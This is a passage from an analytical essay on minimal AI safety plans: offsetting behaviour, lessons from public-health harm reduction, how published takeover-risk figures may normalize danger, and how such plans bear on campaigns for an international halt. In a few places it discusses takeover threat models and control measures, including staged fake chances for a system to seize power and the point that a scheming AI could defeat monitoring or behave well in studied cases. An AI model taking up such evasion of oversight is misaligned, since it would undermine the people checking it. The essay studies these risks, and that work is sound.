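This makes offsetting a bigger worry for some minimal plans than others. In a Plan D race at full speed, companies have almost no restraint left to give up. Under Plan C, a measure that made a leading company's staff feel secure might tempt the company to spend less of its lead on safety. Better safeguards could also shorten a pause like OpenAI's 11-day stop in September 2026.

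Safety measures also differ in how much they encourage a company to speed up. Protecting a model from theft gives the company little reason to do so, because it doesn't make the company's next system any more useful. Making a model more reliable for customers gives the company more reason. Trammell suggests that training chatbots on human ratings, which makes them better behaved, may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable models.

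Suppose three developers each build four generations of AI, and each generation has an independent 2% chance of causing a takeover. The total risk is 1 − 0.98^12, or about 22%. A plan that halves the risk per generation lowers the total to about 11%. If developers offset some of that reduction by building a quarter more generations, the total is about 14%, and most of the plan's benefit remains. They would have to build about twice as many generations to cancel it. If the risk rose with each generation, fewer extra generations would be enough.

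### The other conditions applied to developers

The claim that developers will continue anyway is the closest match with public health, but there is less evidence for it. HRI is describing what has already happened when it says that many people use drugs "despite even the strongest efforts" to prevent it. Nobody has yet made a comparable effort to stop AI developers. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* collects reasons people give for not trying, such as the difficulty of coordinating the whole world and of convincing AI researchers that the danger is real, but these are predictions.

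Stopping AI also looks more feasible than stopping drug use because far fewer actors are involved. Fernandes and colleagues cite an estimate of 12.7–16 million people who inject drugs, while the Future of Life Institute needed to grade only nine AI companies. But a government can't arrest a rival state, and the fear that another country will get there first, which can drive AI development, has no equivalent in drug use.

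It is harder to show that AI safety measures work. Doctors knew how shared needles spread HIV, so they could predict that clean needles would reduce transmission before anyone ran a study. AI developers have no comparable theory. They can measure whether monitoring catches misbehaviour by current systems, but a scheming system might defeat it.

Who adopts a measure also affects how well it works. The National Academies committee cites a finding from a study of seat belt laws that unsafe drivers may be the least likely to start wearing seat belts. The most reckless AI developers, who most need a voluntary plan, may likewise be the last to adopt one. It is also hard to judge a plan by comparing the companies that follow it with those that don't, because the followers were probably more careful to begin with.

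A minimal plan leaves room for prevention if a developer that follows it could still stop later. Monitoring and protection against theft pass this test. A handoff may not, since people might be unable to reverse it. Critics of methadone, a substitute for heroin, similarly feared that it would prolong addiction, and patients do find it at least as hard to give up as heroin. Doctors came to accept it because patients on methadone live longer and function better. But doctors can observe patients for years, and a patient who leaves the programme doesn't end it for everyone else.

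### Where developers differ from drug users

AI developers endanger everyone, while people who inject drugs mostly endanger themselves, though they can pass HIV to their partners. MIRI researchers write in *The Problem* that they expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. Public health can tolerate drug use partly out of respect for people's right to decide what to do with their own bodies, but that reason doesn't apply when a company risks other people's lives.

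Defenders of minimal plans can reply that harm reduction already covers activities that endanger others, such as driving, and that bystanders have the most to gain from safety measures they can't take themselves. This is a good reply, but governments that require seat belts also enforce speed limits and prosecute drunk drivers. Danger to others is a reason to use harm reduction alongside enforcement, not in place of it.

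Offsetting behaviour can also shift danger from the people who benefit from a safeguard to people who don't. When drivers of safer cars take more risks, some of the harm falls on pedestrians. A safeguard that protects an AI company from lawsuits and angry customers might let it release a more dangerous model, leaving the company better off and everyone else worse off. A plan's author should therefore estimate the risk to outsiders separately from the risk to the company.

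Developers also profit from the activity, and governments can regulate them. HRI asks health workers to show compassion and avoid judging drug users, many of whom can't simply quit. A wealthy company can stop if its leaders choose to, so nobody owes it the same patience. The reply is again that its rivals would continue without it, and regulators may take years to act. Minimal measures are useful in the meantime, but this defence doesn't apply to a measure that the company uses to argue against regulation.

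Profit motives also affect whose claims to trust. Because tobacco companies had misled people about the benefits of "light" cigarettes, the National Academies committee wanted extra proof for any new product marketed as reducing harm. An AI company that assesses its own safeguards has a similar conflict of interest, even if its staff are honest.

The most serious difference is that one AI failure could leave no chance to try again. Fernandes and colleagues had 133 studies to draw on because researchers could try something else when a needle programme failed. The committee warned that a failed harm reduction policy can do lasting and widespread damage, though the worst cases it described were far milder than an AI takeover. It suggested a higher standard of proof for such policies, and told governments to take one step at a time and monitor the results closely.

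Defenders answer that researchers can learn from smaller failures, such as the Hugging Face breach, without waiting for a catastrophe, and that waiting for proof could be fatal if the developer goes ahead without the safeguard in the meantime. Both answers work well for monitoring, which a developer can add now and improve later, but badly for a handoff. A scheming system would also behave well in the small cases that people study, and a handoff measure is useful because it lets the developer take a larger risk.

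### Which parts carry over

Car safety is a better precedent for minimal plans than needle exchange. Carmakers profit from a dangerous product, bystanders never agreed to the risk, and governments made the safety features compulsory. An author who follows this precedent would propose measures that a regulator could impose on every developer, and would not treat a company's willingness to adopt them as a favour.

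HRI's preference for small gains among many people over heroic gains among a few also makes sense in a race between AI developers. In the earlier example of two companies that each have a 20% chance of causing a takeover, halving the risk at one company lowered the total from 36% to 28%. Cutting the risk by a quarter at both companies would lower the total by about as much. A measure easy enough for every leading developer to adopt may therefore be worth more than a thorough plan that only the most careful developer will follow.

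Public health's tolerance of drug users doesn't carry over to AI, and neither does its confidence in trial and error. Modest evidence is enough for a measure that adds protection without helping a developer move faster, such as guarding a model against theft. A measure that allows a developer to take a bigger step needs strong evidence that outsiders have checked. If nobody can produce that evidence, the example of public health doesn't justify the step.

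## Checking whether publishing a plan changes what risk people accept

Offsetting behaviour depends on how safe developers feel. A published plan might also change how much danger people regard as normal, even if nobody builds AI faster because of it. Shlegeris gives the best first-hand account of this change, which he noticed in himself.

### Shlegeris's regret about his talk

In a 2023 conference talk in San Francisco, Shlegeris described the plan he then favoured for aligning very powerful AI. He imagined a company, Magma, that has nearly built a system capable of transforming the world and expects a rival's AI to cause a catastrophe if Magma does nothing. But if Magma uses its own system too freely, that system may take over. Shlegeris suggested that other AIs could help people check the system's work, and that staff could stage fake opportunities for it to seize power. He compared the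 staged opportunities to King Lear pretending to hand over his kingdom, then watching his daughters for a week.

When he posted the transcript, he added an introduction calling his attitude to the risk "way too blasé". He thought that if companies followed this kind of plan and deployed transformative AI within ten years, there was roughly a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover. It seemed totally unacceptable to him for companies to impose that risk on the world by themselves. He thought the benefits of AI might be enormous, but that getting them a decade sooner wasn't worth the risk.

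He gave two explanations for losing sight of how terrible 10–20% is. His own estimate used to be much higher, so the new one felt "pretty chill and low". He also spent a lot of time arguing with people who were far more pessimistic, and slipped into trying to persuade them that a plan was more likely to work than they thought. He realised his mistake mostly by talking to Greenblatt and to Beth Barnes, who was developing safety standards for AI companies. His plan probably would not have met the standards she wanted.

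Shlegeris wished he had opened the talk by warning that this was not the plan humanity deserves. He wrote that a developer in Magma's position should work hard to find alternatives, and should follow the plan only in exceptionally dire circumstances that were already a massive failure of coordination. He had also become more hopeful that companies could be persuaded to take more care. He found it plausible that people worried about takeover should aim for an overall risk of 1%, not about 10%. Companies could get closer to that by automating AI research over a decade instead of a year, and by finding much better evidence of safety than rough behavioural tests.

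He still thought the plan worth promoting because he expected developers to do something even riskier. He wanted people to work on getting developers to follow a plan at least as good as his, rather than spend all their effort devising a better one.

Shlegeris describes only his own thinking, not how his listeners reacted. Publishing the plan did not cause him to lose his sense of proportion, because he had already lost it when he wrote the talk. But he works on AI takeover for a living and had every reason to take the number seriously, so if this could happen to him, it can probably happen to other experts too.

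Publishing a plan can change how likely people think a takeover is, how large a chance of one they will accept, or both. Somebody who reads a plan, raises their estimate from 2% to 15%, and accepts 15% as normal has become both more pessimistic and more tolerant of risk. Critics who warn of risk normalization are worried about how much risk people will accept, but most experiments measure how likely people think a takeover is.

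### Anchoring on a number

People estimating an unfamiliar quantity tend to start from any number they have just seen and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. In the best-known demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked them what percentage of United Nations members were African. The median answer was 45% when the wheel stopped at 65 and 25% when it stopped at 10.

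Plous, in *Anchoring and Adjustment*, tried something similar with a danger that people had already thought about and feared. Between January 1985 and May 1987, he surveyed more than 2,000 people. He first asked some of them whether the chance of a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union was above or below 1%. He asked others the same question with 90% or 99%, and gave a comparison group no number. Everyone then gave their own estimate. People who had seen 1% gave lower estimates than the comparison group, and people who had seen 90% or 99% gave higher ones. Familiarity with nuclear issues and worry about war made no significant difference.

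Expertise doesn't seem to protect people much from anchoring. Plous describes a study by Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale in which dozens of estate agents toured a house officially appraised at $135,000. Each agent received the same ten pages of information, except for the asking price. Agents who saw $119,900 valued the house at about $114,000 on average, and those who saw $149,900 at about $129,000. Only one in ten named the asking price among their top three considerations.

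The way a survey asks about the risk of human extinction can greatly change people's answers. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate was a 2% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then gave their estimate by filling in the blank in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. It isn't clear whether the "1 in X" format or the examples caused most of the drop. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on experts, many of whom already had considered views, but nobody had tested that.

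Anchoring would make some readers of a plan calmer and others more worried. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the median AI researcher in a 2023 survey gave a 5% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. A published figure of 15% should raise that researcher's estimate and lower the estimate of someone who thinks takeover is more likely than not. So the people most at risk of false comfort are those who were most worried to begin with, which fits what happened to Shlegeris.

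Plous thinks people find it hard to ignore an anchor even when they try, so he recommends imagining an equally extreme number in the opposite direction. An author who publishes a 15% risk over ten years could give readers a second anchor by printing 0.1% beside it, which is roughly what the British limit for the public would allow over the same period.

### Comparison with a worse alternative

In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) studied how people judge one terrible option beside another. In fourteen online survey experiments, they asked nearly 3,000 Americans about using nuclear weapons in a war, varying how many troops the country could expect to lose if it continued fighting on the ground. They concluded that support for nuclear strikes is increased by comparative evaluation (judging an option beside another instead of by itself), gut feelings, and psychic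 numbing (the tendency for large numbers of deaths to lose their emotional force).

That study is more relevant to minimal plans than most research on anchoring, because its participants were deciding whether something horrific was acceptable. The comparison is still imperfect, because they judged a deliberate attack in an imaginary war, whereas a plan's readers judge an accidental catastrophe that might also kill them.

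Comparing risks can be reasonable, as the example of the surgeon with the dying patient shows, but it misleads people when it leaves out a third option. In the earlier invented example, a plan with a 35% risk looked good next to the company's current practice, at 45%, but bad next to a halt, at 10%. An author can measure the effect of leaving out the halt by showing some readers only the 35% and 45% figures and others all three. If support for the plan is much lower among readers who see all three, the other readers accepted the plan because they weren't shown the halt.

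Shlegeris compared himself with other people as well as with plans. Being around pessimists made 10–20% feel low to him, without necessarily changing his estimate. The estimate a person gives can also change depending on whom they are talking to. In the discussion of *Existential risk from AI survey results*, one commenter admitted giving oddly low probabilities of transformative AI within ten years to people who might be put off by high ones. The commenter did this unintentionally and noticed only after two conversations.

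### Leaving the danger to somebody else

Shlegeris gave another reason why he often didn't think about the danger. He saw his job as technical research that helps developers make the best of whatever situation they are in, and thought it was someone else's job to keep them out of that situation. In the talk he said he worried about a period of only one or two years, in which AI would go from fairly unimportant to overwhelming. He regarded problems outside that period as "someone else's problem".

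Specialists have to work like this to get anything done, but this is a problem if everybody does it at once. For example, a safety researcher may assume that governments will handle the race while an official assumes that the researcher's plan has handled the risk.

In a 1968 experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom with someone who then seemed to have a seizure. Of 13 students who thought nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of 13 who believed that four more people were listening. The experiment is only loosely relevant, because the students were deciding whether to act in an emergency, not what level of risk to accept. They also couldn't find out what the other listeners were doing, while a plan's author can. Leaving part of the job to Shlegeris's "someone else" is sensible if the author can name someone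 with the budget and power to slow developers down, but otherwise nobody is doing that part.

### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase "normalization of deviance" to explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven in January 1986. Rubber seals in a booster rocket joint had failed and let hot gas escape. Engineers had been finding damaged seals after flights since 1981, although the design allowed for no damage. Each time, they and their managers worked out why the damage was tolerable, and the next shuttle came back safely. After a few years they expected some damage. In her 1996 study, Vaughan concluded that people had mostly followed NASA's procedures for accepting risk, so she did not blame the disaster on rule-breaking.

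The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the Challenger inquiry, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

Vaughan studied one organisation after it had failed, so her method can't show how many organisations tolerate similar warning signs and never have an accident. The process she described also takes years of repeated successes, so it fits a company carrying out a plan better than people who read the plan in a forum post. OpenAI's decision to let its hacking test continue after an alert in June 2026 looks like an early step in that process, though one decision isn't enough to establish a pattern.

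A written plan could even protect against this sort of drift. If a company commits in advance to stop when it sees a particular warning sign, its staff can notice later that they saw the sign and carried on. This is harder to notice under a looser plan. Clymer compares his own proposal, *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, to a playbook that players can't follow exactly because they must respond to new information. That is realistic, but it makes a sensible adjustment harder to distinguish from a lowered standard.

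### Whether the number alarms people instead

A plan with an acknowledged 15% chance of catastrophe might shock readers. Most people have never seen an expert calmly recommend something that could kill them, and half the Australians in Noetel's survey said they would refuse even a 1% risk in exchange for huge benefits.

The closest thing to a test was an event at Harvard in March 2026. Soares gave a 13-minute talk on why advanced AI could cause extinction, the physicist Greg Kestin put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and then the audience asked questions. Of the roughly 180 people who came, 89 answered the same survey before and after. Kestin and Soares asked them to estimate the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from around 50% to around 70%, and the average rose by 6 percentage points.

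| How much people already knew | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Agreement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority was already at 93% and rose to 96%, while strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%.

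People can therefore become more worried in an hour, particularly if the subject is new to them. The survey has serious gaps as evidence about minimal plans. The audience heard a case for near-certain disaster, not a plan with a 15% risk. Attendees were already ten times as pessimistic as the median AI researcher, and nobody surveyed a comparison group who heard a different talk. Some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who was one of the study's two authors. The "experts" who became less worried were only two people out of ten.

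If the pattern did hold for plans, it would matter who reads them. A journalist or an official who came across a minimal plan might be horrified, while the safety researchers who read most such plans would hardly react.

People can also worry about a risk, or rate it as high, without acting on it. Matthew Rendall of the University of Nottingham notes that surveys find Americans and Russians surprisingly ready to believe that nuclear war is likely, but argues that psychological biases keep the threat from getting the attention it deserves.

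In his *Book Review* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, Alexander observes that moderates and MIRI each believe their own honest message is also the more persuasive one. Moderates think caution keeps academics, companies and governments listening, while MIRI thinks the public is tired of careful wording and might respond to a blunt warning. It would be a lucky coincidence if both were right about their own audiences, and Alexander offers no experiment to decide between them.

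### The "missing mood" exchange

The same book set off an argument about tone in 2025. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, posted a mini-review on Twitter that got more than 100,000 views. He called the risk of a misaligned takeover "enormously important", but criticised the book's arguments and said the halt it proposed was extremely unlikely to happen and could backfire.

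Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that MacAskill seemed to be relying on several debatable assumptions, such as gradual progress and careful companies, and that it would be hard to be more than 90% confident in all of them together. That left at least a 10% chance of ruin, and Bensinger expected anyone who believed this to write in a different mood. He wrote that you would stop your family from boarding a plane with a one in ten chance of crashing, and that if it were the only plane out of a war zone, you would be desperate for a better option and loud about how dire things were.

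MacAskill answered that Bensinger had misread him on several points. He puts the risk of takeover between 1% and 40%, favours trying many technical and political measures at once, and wants humanity to have the option of slowing down. But he was somewhat sympathetic to the complaint about a "missing mood", because many readers would not know his wider views. He said he was happy to call the current situation crazy.

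Before MacAskill replied, Shlegeris asked Bensinger how he interpreted the words "enormously important". Bensinger said the line had not really stood out to him, and that MacAskill might have been politely describing a 1 in 10,000 chance that was still among society's worst risks. He conceded that he had been overconfident, partly because he still associated MacAskill with older, more relaxed opinions, but maintained that most readers of the review would interpret it much as he had. Shlegeris disagreed, and reported that the AI models he had asked also found Bensinger's summary unfair.

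MacAskill was reviewing a book that treats disaster as nearly certain, so he mostly argued that the risk was lower than that. Shlegeris had described falling into the same role with his pessimistic friends. An author in that position can believe the danger is dreadful and still mention it only in passing.

The exchange shows that a careful, well-informed reader can fail to take in a sentence about risk, but not that most readers do, or that they end up more tolerant of danger. Bensinger and Shlegeris made opposite predictions about ordinary readers, and a few hundred survey responses could have shown who was right.

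MacAskill also thought a darker mood has drawbacks. He had spoken to someone who took the risk of AI takeover seriously and could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety. That person equated AI safety with stopping AI development, which they considered a dumb idea, and the conversation went nowhere. MacAskill guessed that an article by Yudkowsky in *Time* was a big reason. He also worried that people might give up if told that only an international ban could save them, though he did not think this excused misleading anyone.

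### Disclaimers in published plans

Pessimists at MIRI want plans published, and Rob Bensinger wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares even welcomed one from OpenAI that they disagreed with. So the practical question is what an author should say alongside a plan. Most authors include warnings, but about different things.

| Plan | Warning about quality | Warning about danger | Warning about use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
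| Shlegeris's talk, in the introduction he added later | His attitude was "way too blasé" | A 10–20% chance of takeover | Only for dire circumstances, and developers should look for alternatives |
| Hobbhahn's plan | A "low-effort post" that gives only his own opinion | Nowhere near sufficient | Written for a developer that accepts at most three months' delay |
| Clymer's plan | A "rough-and-ready playbook" | "A dangerous plan for a dangerous world" | Not meant to let a company justify its actions |
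| Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap | A very rough draft | Takeover is arguably the most likely outcome | Advice for a company with limited resources, not a prediction |

Warnings about a plan's quality do the least to prevent normalization. A reader who learns that a plan is a rough draft may think a polished version would be safe, when the real problem is that the company has too little time. Hobbhahn opens by saying how much effort he put in and that he does not speak for Apollo Research, which doesn't help readers judge how many people might die.

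Clymer's warning about use is unusual because he anticipates a company quoting the plan in its own defence. Of the four warnings, only Shlegeris's is one in which the writer tells the developer to look for a way out. It is also the only one with a number, and he wrote it after the audience had left.

A warning can also be too strong. The commenter on *What's the short timeline plan?* who thought Hobbhahn had exaggerated the danger made the opposite complaint to the critics of normalization. An author who answers every charge of complacency with more alarming language will eventually claim more risk than the evidence supports, and readers who notice may discount the rest of what the author says.

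### Asking strangers to summarise the plan

Few people read a whole plan, and most of its influence probably comes through summaries. Mowshowitz predicted that people summarising Plan A in a few sentences would mention slowing down, making a deal with China, monitoring large concentrations of computing power, threatening to destroy the data centres of anyone who cheats, and still reaching superintelligence by 2040. His list doesn't include the chance of catastrophe. Axios reduced the plan to slowing everything down, which Mowshowitz called technically correct but easy to misread.

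Other summaries have kept more of the information about risk. The writer Pablo Stafforini's website has an AI-generated abstract of Greenblatt's article on Plans A to E, which includes the article's range of takeover risks, from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. *Distillation of the AI2040 Alignment Roadmap*, a reader's reorganised version of the roadmap, repeats the warning about the rough draft near the top and includes the passage on the likelihood of takeover, but its short summary for readers in a hurry mentions neither. A number may be easier to keep in a summary than a phrase such as "arguably the most likely outcome", though a few examples can't establish that.

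In a 2015 laboratory experiment, Mehdi Moussaïd and two colleagues passed information about the benefits and harms of a disputed antibacterial chemical along chains of ten people. The messages became shorter and less accurate, and people adjusted them to fit what they already believed about the risk. The danger was modest and familiar, unlike an AI catastrophe, but the result suggests that someone relaxed about AI will leave out the warnings when summarising a minimal plan, and someone frightened will leave out the safeguards.

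An author can check before publishing:

1. Give the draft to people who have no connection with AI safety.
2. Take it away and ask each of them to explain it to a colleague in three sentences.
3. Count how many summaries mention the chance of catastrophe, the conditions under which the plan applies, and the author's preference for something safer.
4. Show only the summaries to new people, and ask them how likely a takeover is and what chance of it they would accept.

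Ten readers are enough for a rough check. If only half of all readers would mention the draft's warning, there is about a 5% chance that eight or more out of ten would. So if eight mention it, the author can be fairly confident that most similar readers would too. If only three do, the author should rewrite the draft. Comparing two drafts takes more people. If 60% of readers would mention the warning after reading one draft and 40% after reading the other, an author needs about 100 readers per draft to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

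Putting a plan's assumptions in its title is an easy improvement to try. A commenter suggested calling Hobbhahn's proposal a short timelines plan that assumes governments do not get involved and the main tools available are technical. The name is clumsy, but people who cite a plan nearly always repeat its title and often skip its introduction.

To find out whether plans normalize risk, researchers would also need to put the same questions to a group who read no plan. If people who read the plan would accept a 10% risk and people who hadn't would accept 1%, that would be evidence for the critics' objection. If both groups would accept 1% but the readers thought takeover more likely, the plan would have alarmed people without making them more tolerant of risk. Researchers should also test employees of AI companies, since they would carry out the plan and may react quite differently from other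 participants.

Reading a plan once won't reproduce what happened to Shlegeris, whose sense of the danger faded over years of work and argument. Authors can check themselves for the same change by writing down the highest risk they would accept today and rereading the note a year later.

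## Weighing a plan's effect on campaigns for an international halt

A reader could be just as alarmed after reading a minimal plan and still stop campaigning for a halt, because the plan seems more practical. Whether that would be a loss depends on how likely a halt was, how safe it would have been, and how much the plan achieves. People who argue about minimal plans often disagree about these things without stating their estimates.

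### Two camps or two plans

In October 2025, Max Tegmark's *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* divided people who worry about AI into two camps. Camp A wants to race to superintelligence safely, while Camp B does not want a race. Members of Camp A usually think superintelligence is inevitable, because of capitalism or China, for example, so they would rather their own company or country built it first.

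Tegmark based the division on two public statements. In 2023 people from both camps, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A 2025 statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Tegmark invited the heads of all the leading US AI companies to sign, and none did. But more of their staff probably support the ban than signed the statement. An employee of one of the companies told him they would have signed if they hadn't feared for their career, and he offered to collect pledges from people willing to sign if, for example, ten colleagues did too.

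A commenter who evidently works at OpenAI encouraged colleagues to sign if they wanted to, but disagreed with the statement. Superintelligence has no agreed definition, and the commenter expected a ban to drive companies or countries to develop it in secret. Others worried that asking people which side they were on would deepen the division. One commenter welcomed the split because it ended an alliance between people with opposite goals.

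*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply to Tegmark, replaces the camps with two jobs. Plan 1 is to get countries to stop the race and build aligned superintelligence later. Plan 2 is to make the transition go well even if the race continues, which includes writing minimal plans. The writer, a pessimist about alignment who was moving to Plan 1, argued that a person can put most of their hope in Plan 2 and still think Plan 1 would be good if it worked. The writer said doubters should ask whether an international halt would be worse than the default without coordination, and avoid the easy mistake of comparing it with an ideal slowdown later.

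One commenter did see a conflict, though, because anyone who is not trying to stop the race, and who thinks their own side takes alignment more seriously than its rivals do, has a reason to want that side to go faster. This applies to some minimal plans more than others. Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap needs a company with a lead, because the lead gives it time for safety work, so the roadmap's supporters have a reason to want that company to stay ahead. Monitoring AI agents helps a company whether or not it has a lead.

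### What campaigners want instead

MIRI's draft treaty, published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that limits how much computation anyone may use to train an AI model. The coalition would ban training above 10^24 FLOP (basic arithmetic operations) and would approve and monitor training between 10^22 and 10^24. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the ban would rule out new models on even that scale. People could still use existing models.

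Inspectors would need to know where the chips are. Nobody could keep more than 16 top-end chips together (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility. The coalition would first sanction a country that broke the rules, and could go as far as disrupting its AI projects.

The draft also restricts research, which Scher and colleagues say they regret. Better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by about three times a year. After five years at that rate, a training run at the legal limit would achieve what takes 243 times as much computation today. A single advance can also bring a large jump, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, cut the computation needed about sevenfold by itself. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research, few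 enough for governments to rely on interviews and whistleblowers.

Scher and colleagues concede that a halt would sacrifice useful AI and the United States' lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and create some openings for authoritarian governments. They still consider racing worse on any estimate that puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more. This is awkward for people who propose minimal plans, because some of them expect a takeover risk above 10% even if a company follows their advice.

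They also admit that the political will does not exist, so they suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, separate the ability to stop from the decision to stop. They call the ability an "off switch", by which they mean the laws, institutions and technology that would let governments halt AI development whenever they chose. They think even people who oppose a halt today should want one. They rated four possible futures for the danger each involves:

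| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in, such as a permanent dictatorship |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off switch, then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| The US government races to build AI itself | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, as now | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage one another's AI | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

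These are the judgements of two MIRI researchers, Barnett and Scher, who prefer the top row. They rate a halt as if governments had already achieved it, and they list "difficult to implement" among its drawbacks. The table also has no row for light regulation in which companies follow a good minimal plan. A defender would say that such a plan could lower the risk of losing control from high to medium, and MIRI would say that the risk would still be high.

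There is a case for pursuing both a halt and a minimal plan. A plan that depends on eight steps, each with a 90% chance of working, has a 43% chance of succeeding. Three separate approaches that each have only a 30% chance give a 66% chance that at least one works, provided they are independent. The two mostly fail for different reasons, since governments may never agree to a halt, and a minimal plan may fail because a company is careless or alignment is too hard. But they are not independent if working on one reduces the other's chance of success.

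### Slowing down or shutting down

Neither Plan A nor Plan S is a minimal plan, but the argument between their supporters shows how safe people expect a halt to be. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that his main objection to Plan S, a shutdown, is that it would probably collapse eventually, and companies would then race at full speed. He also worries about secret projects. Under Plan A, the open projects can move fast enough to stay ahead of a hidden one, but not too fast, because the hidden one is probably stealing from them. Under Plan S, the open projects would stand still while the hidden one caught up. He adds that a pause at about the level of human experts would bring most of the economic benefits.

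He said he might switch to Plan S if it proved more feasible and stable, and that nobody, including people in Washington, can predict what will be politically feasible in a few years. A member of the AI Futures Project team commented under its announcement that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

A shutdown could be safer than Plan A even if it had some chance of collapsing. Suppose, for illustration, that a shutdown leaves a 5% risk of catastrophe if it holds and 50% if it collapses. Its overall risk is then lower than the 15% Kokotajlo gives for Plan A as long as the chance of collapse is below 22%. A collapse after twenty years would also be less dangerous than a race today if researchers had used the time well. If the delay cut the later risk from 50% to 30%, the shutdown could have a 40% chance of collapse and still match Plan A. Katja Grace complained in AI Impacts that people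 tend to treat any delay that can't last forever as no delay at all.

Supporters of the two plans disagree about what humanity would do with the extra decades. One commenter under the announcement wanted to use them to raise human intelligence, arguing that people now may be as far from solving alignment as the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon. One of the scenario's authors thought widespread enhancement was unlikely even in 60 years.

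Plan A requires companies to publish their research so that outsiders can check it, while MIRI's treaty would stop much of that research. A commenter argued that open research might produce an algorithm so efficient that limits on data centres would no longer matter. Another replied that if only the US and Chinese governments knew of such an algorithm, each could run it without the other finding out. Kokotajlo pointed out that nobody can uninvent an algorithm, which is why his plan slows algorithmic progress and allows more chips. A few years of Plan A might therefore make a later shutdown harder.

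The early steps are much the same for both plans. Both deals require governments to know where the chips are and what they are being used for, and Kokotajlo lists tracking chips and protecting whistleblowers among the things the United States could do now. A campaigner can work on these without choosing between the plans.

### How a minimal plan could help or hurt a campaign

A minimal plan could hurt the campaign for a halt by drawing funding away from it. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* claims that Plan 2 gets far more funding than Plan 1, and that even people who prefer Plan 2 should therefore put extra money into Plan 1. *which side of the ai safety community are you in*, an Effective Altruism Forum post sharing Tegmark's argument, claims that most of the effective altruism movement's money and influence is in Camp A. Neither gives figures.

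The claim is probably true if it includes what AI companies spend on their own safety staff, since no company has much reason to pay people to shut it down. It is less clear for charitable money. Tegmark's Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency in 2021 that was worth hundreds of millions of dollars on paper, though the institute also works on other dangers. The comparison also depends on how AI policy work is counted. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* excludes most of it from Plan 1 because it does little about extinction.

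A funding gap would not show that minimal plans caused it. Grace wrote in December 2022, before any of the minimal plans described here, that people worried about AI had long dismissed or ignored the idea of slowing it down. She noticed that they were willing to attempt hugely ambitious technical projects but gave up on political ones that were perhaps about as difficult. Minimal plans may reflect this existing preference for technical projects.

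Suppose that Plan 2 is five times as promising as Plan 1 but gets twenty times the money, and that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the money already spent. The next dollar would then do four times as much good in Plan 1. Political campaigns may not work like that, because a treaty campaign could achieve nothing until it is large enough for politicians to notice.

Minimal plans may hurt the campaign for a halt mainly by leaving fewer people willing to support it publicly. The loss of working hours may matter less, since many technical researchers would make poor lobbyists. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* argues that sincere people who work on surviving a race often share workplaces and friends with others who mainly want the status of building superintelligence, and so become reluctant to say that a halt would be good. If so, the harm comes from these researchers' social and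 professional circles, and a plan's author could limit it by endorsing a halt in the plan.

Politicians might also take a plan as a reason to wait, which could make a halt less safe even if it didn't make one less likely. Scher and colleagues point out that once somebody has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new ones. During the delay, more chips would spread around the world, and governments would have more time to build secret data centres.

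A minimal plan could also help, since it reduces the danger before a halt starts, and if one never happens. Monitoring may catch an AI system misbehaving and give officials a reason to act. Campaigners can quote strong arguments for a halt from the plans, such as Greenblatt and Larsen's view that takeover is arguably the most likely outcome for a responsible company.

According to a comment under *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, some people outside the halt campaign would race to build AI that frightens world leaders, persuade them with it, and then use their lead to work on safety. Campaigners would hardly count this as help, because it requires the race they want to stop.

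### Experiments on moderate and radical options

In two online experiments published in 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg had 2,772 people read about activist groups campaigning on animal rights or climate change. When one group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, people saw a moderate group in the same movement as less extreme, identified with it more and supported it more. A radical agenda alone did not have this effect.

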